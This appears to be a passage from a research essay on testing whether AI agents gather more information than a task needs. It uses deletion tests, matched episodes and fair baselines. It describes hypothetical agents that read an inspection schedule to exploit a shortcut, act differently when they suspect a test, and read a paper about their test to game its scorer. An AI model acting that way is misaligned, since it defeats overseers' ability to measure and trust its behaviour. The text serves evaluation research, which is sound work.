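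The tester should leave earlier deletions in place. Suppose an agent has read the same delivery address in two files. Blanking out either file alone does no harm, so a tester who restored each file before trying the next would wrongly conclude that the agent needed neither. The method is slow, and its result depends on the order of the deletions. It also tends to understate the excess, because a more capable agent might have managed with even less information.

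### What counts as needed

All of this assumes that people can define doing a job "equally well", and the obvious definition, earning as much reward, doesn't work. No agent can earn as much as D without reading the inspection schedule, so by that definition D needs the schedule and its strategic looking isn't excessive. The baseline has to come from the *intended* ways of doing the job. The reward doesn't identify these, so somebody has to write down that taking the shortcut doesn't count.

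Another problem is that an observation can look unneeded in hindsight even when the agent had good reason to make it. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of four drawers. In hindsight, the robot only needed to open one, but even the best possible searcher opens 2.5 on average. A tester who counted every wrong drawer as unneeded would therefore find fault with a perfect robot. A fair test compares the robot with the best searcher that starts with the same knowledge. The office agent that opened a spreadsheet because it had the same name as the report it was working on also does better by this standard.

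Even then, there may be no sharp line between enough and too much. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of its jobs after two looks each and 96% after ten. Whether it needed the other eight looks depends on how much the extra percentage point matters, and it matters far more when giving somebody medicine than when fetching a cup. Testers could avoid choosing a cut-off by publishing the whole curve of success against sensing. They should also count safety checks as part of the job. A robot that looks behind itself before reversing will almost always find nobody there, so a deletion test with too few episodes would classify the look as unneeded.

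People also disagree about what is appropriate. Shen and colleagues used five doctoral-level raters, all familiar with American norms, who still disagreed about some actions. The models' ratings of the same actions varied less, so using a model as the judge could understate how much people disagree.

The definition is hardest to apply to a persistent assistant that watches for needs its user hasn't mentioned, because without a fixed task there is no baseline to subtract. The matched episodes still work, because they compare the agent with itself and nobody has to say what it needed. The tester only has to name a fact that the assistant shouldn't be looking for and change how useful that fact is.

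### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual. An inspection schedule left next to a tempting shortcut looks like a trap, particularly in the useful version, and that version has to work for the test to find strategic looking. Suppose that D opens the file 55% of the time when it suspects nothing and 5% of the time when it suspects a test, and that it is suspicious in 80% of episodes. Its opening rate in the useful version would be

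0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%

Its score for strategic looking would then fall from 49 points to 9, although its behaviour in real use would be the same.

Developers already worry that models will recognize tests. Google DeepMind's challenges use realistic invented names and email addresses because a model might recognize the test from obviously fake ones. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Realistic details may not be enough if the agent has read about the test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had read the research paper on their test and used it to guess, incorrectly, how the scorer worked.

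Testers can start from records of real jobs and change only the pay and the file. They can then mix these episodes with real ones and ask another capable model to pick out the tests. If that model does no better than chance, the agent under test probably can't tell either. A company could also plant nothing and compare real jobs in which a fact happened to be useful with ones in which it wasn't. This is much harder for an agent to recognise as a test, but real jobs differ in many other ways, so the comparison would be less controlled.

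Developers should also avoid training agents on these episodes. An agent that loses reward for opening the schedule might learn to leave such files alone everywhere, or only when the situation resembles the test. Its score would improve by the same amount in both cases. Developers who want to train against the behaviour need to measure the result on a separate set of episodes, with different files and different reasons to look.

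The protected fact can be whether a job is a test. An agent that behaves the same in tests and in real use has no reason to find out which one it is in. A tester could put the answer somewhere the agent doesn't need to look, such as in a deployment record in another folder, and count how often the agent opens the record. Versions where the answer is useful or absent are easy to build. A version where it is useless is much harder, because the tester would have to make sure that the agent gained nothing by behaving differently in tests, and an agent with goals of its own might gain something the tester doesn't know about.
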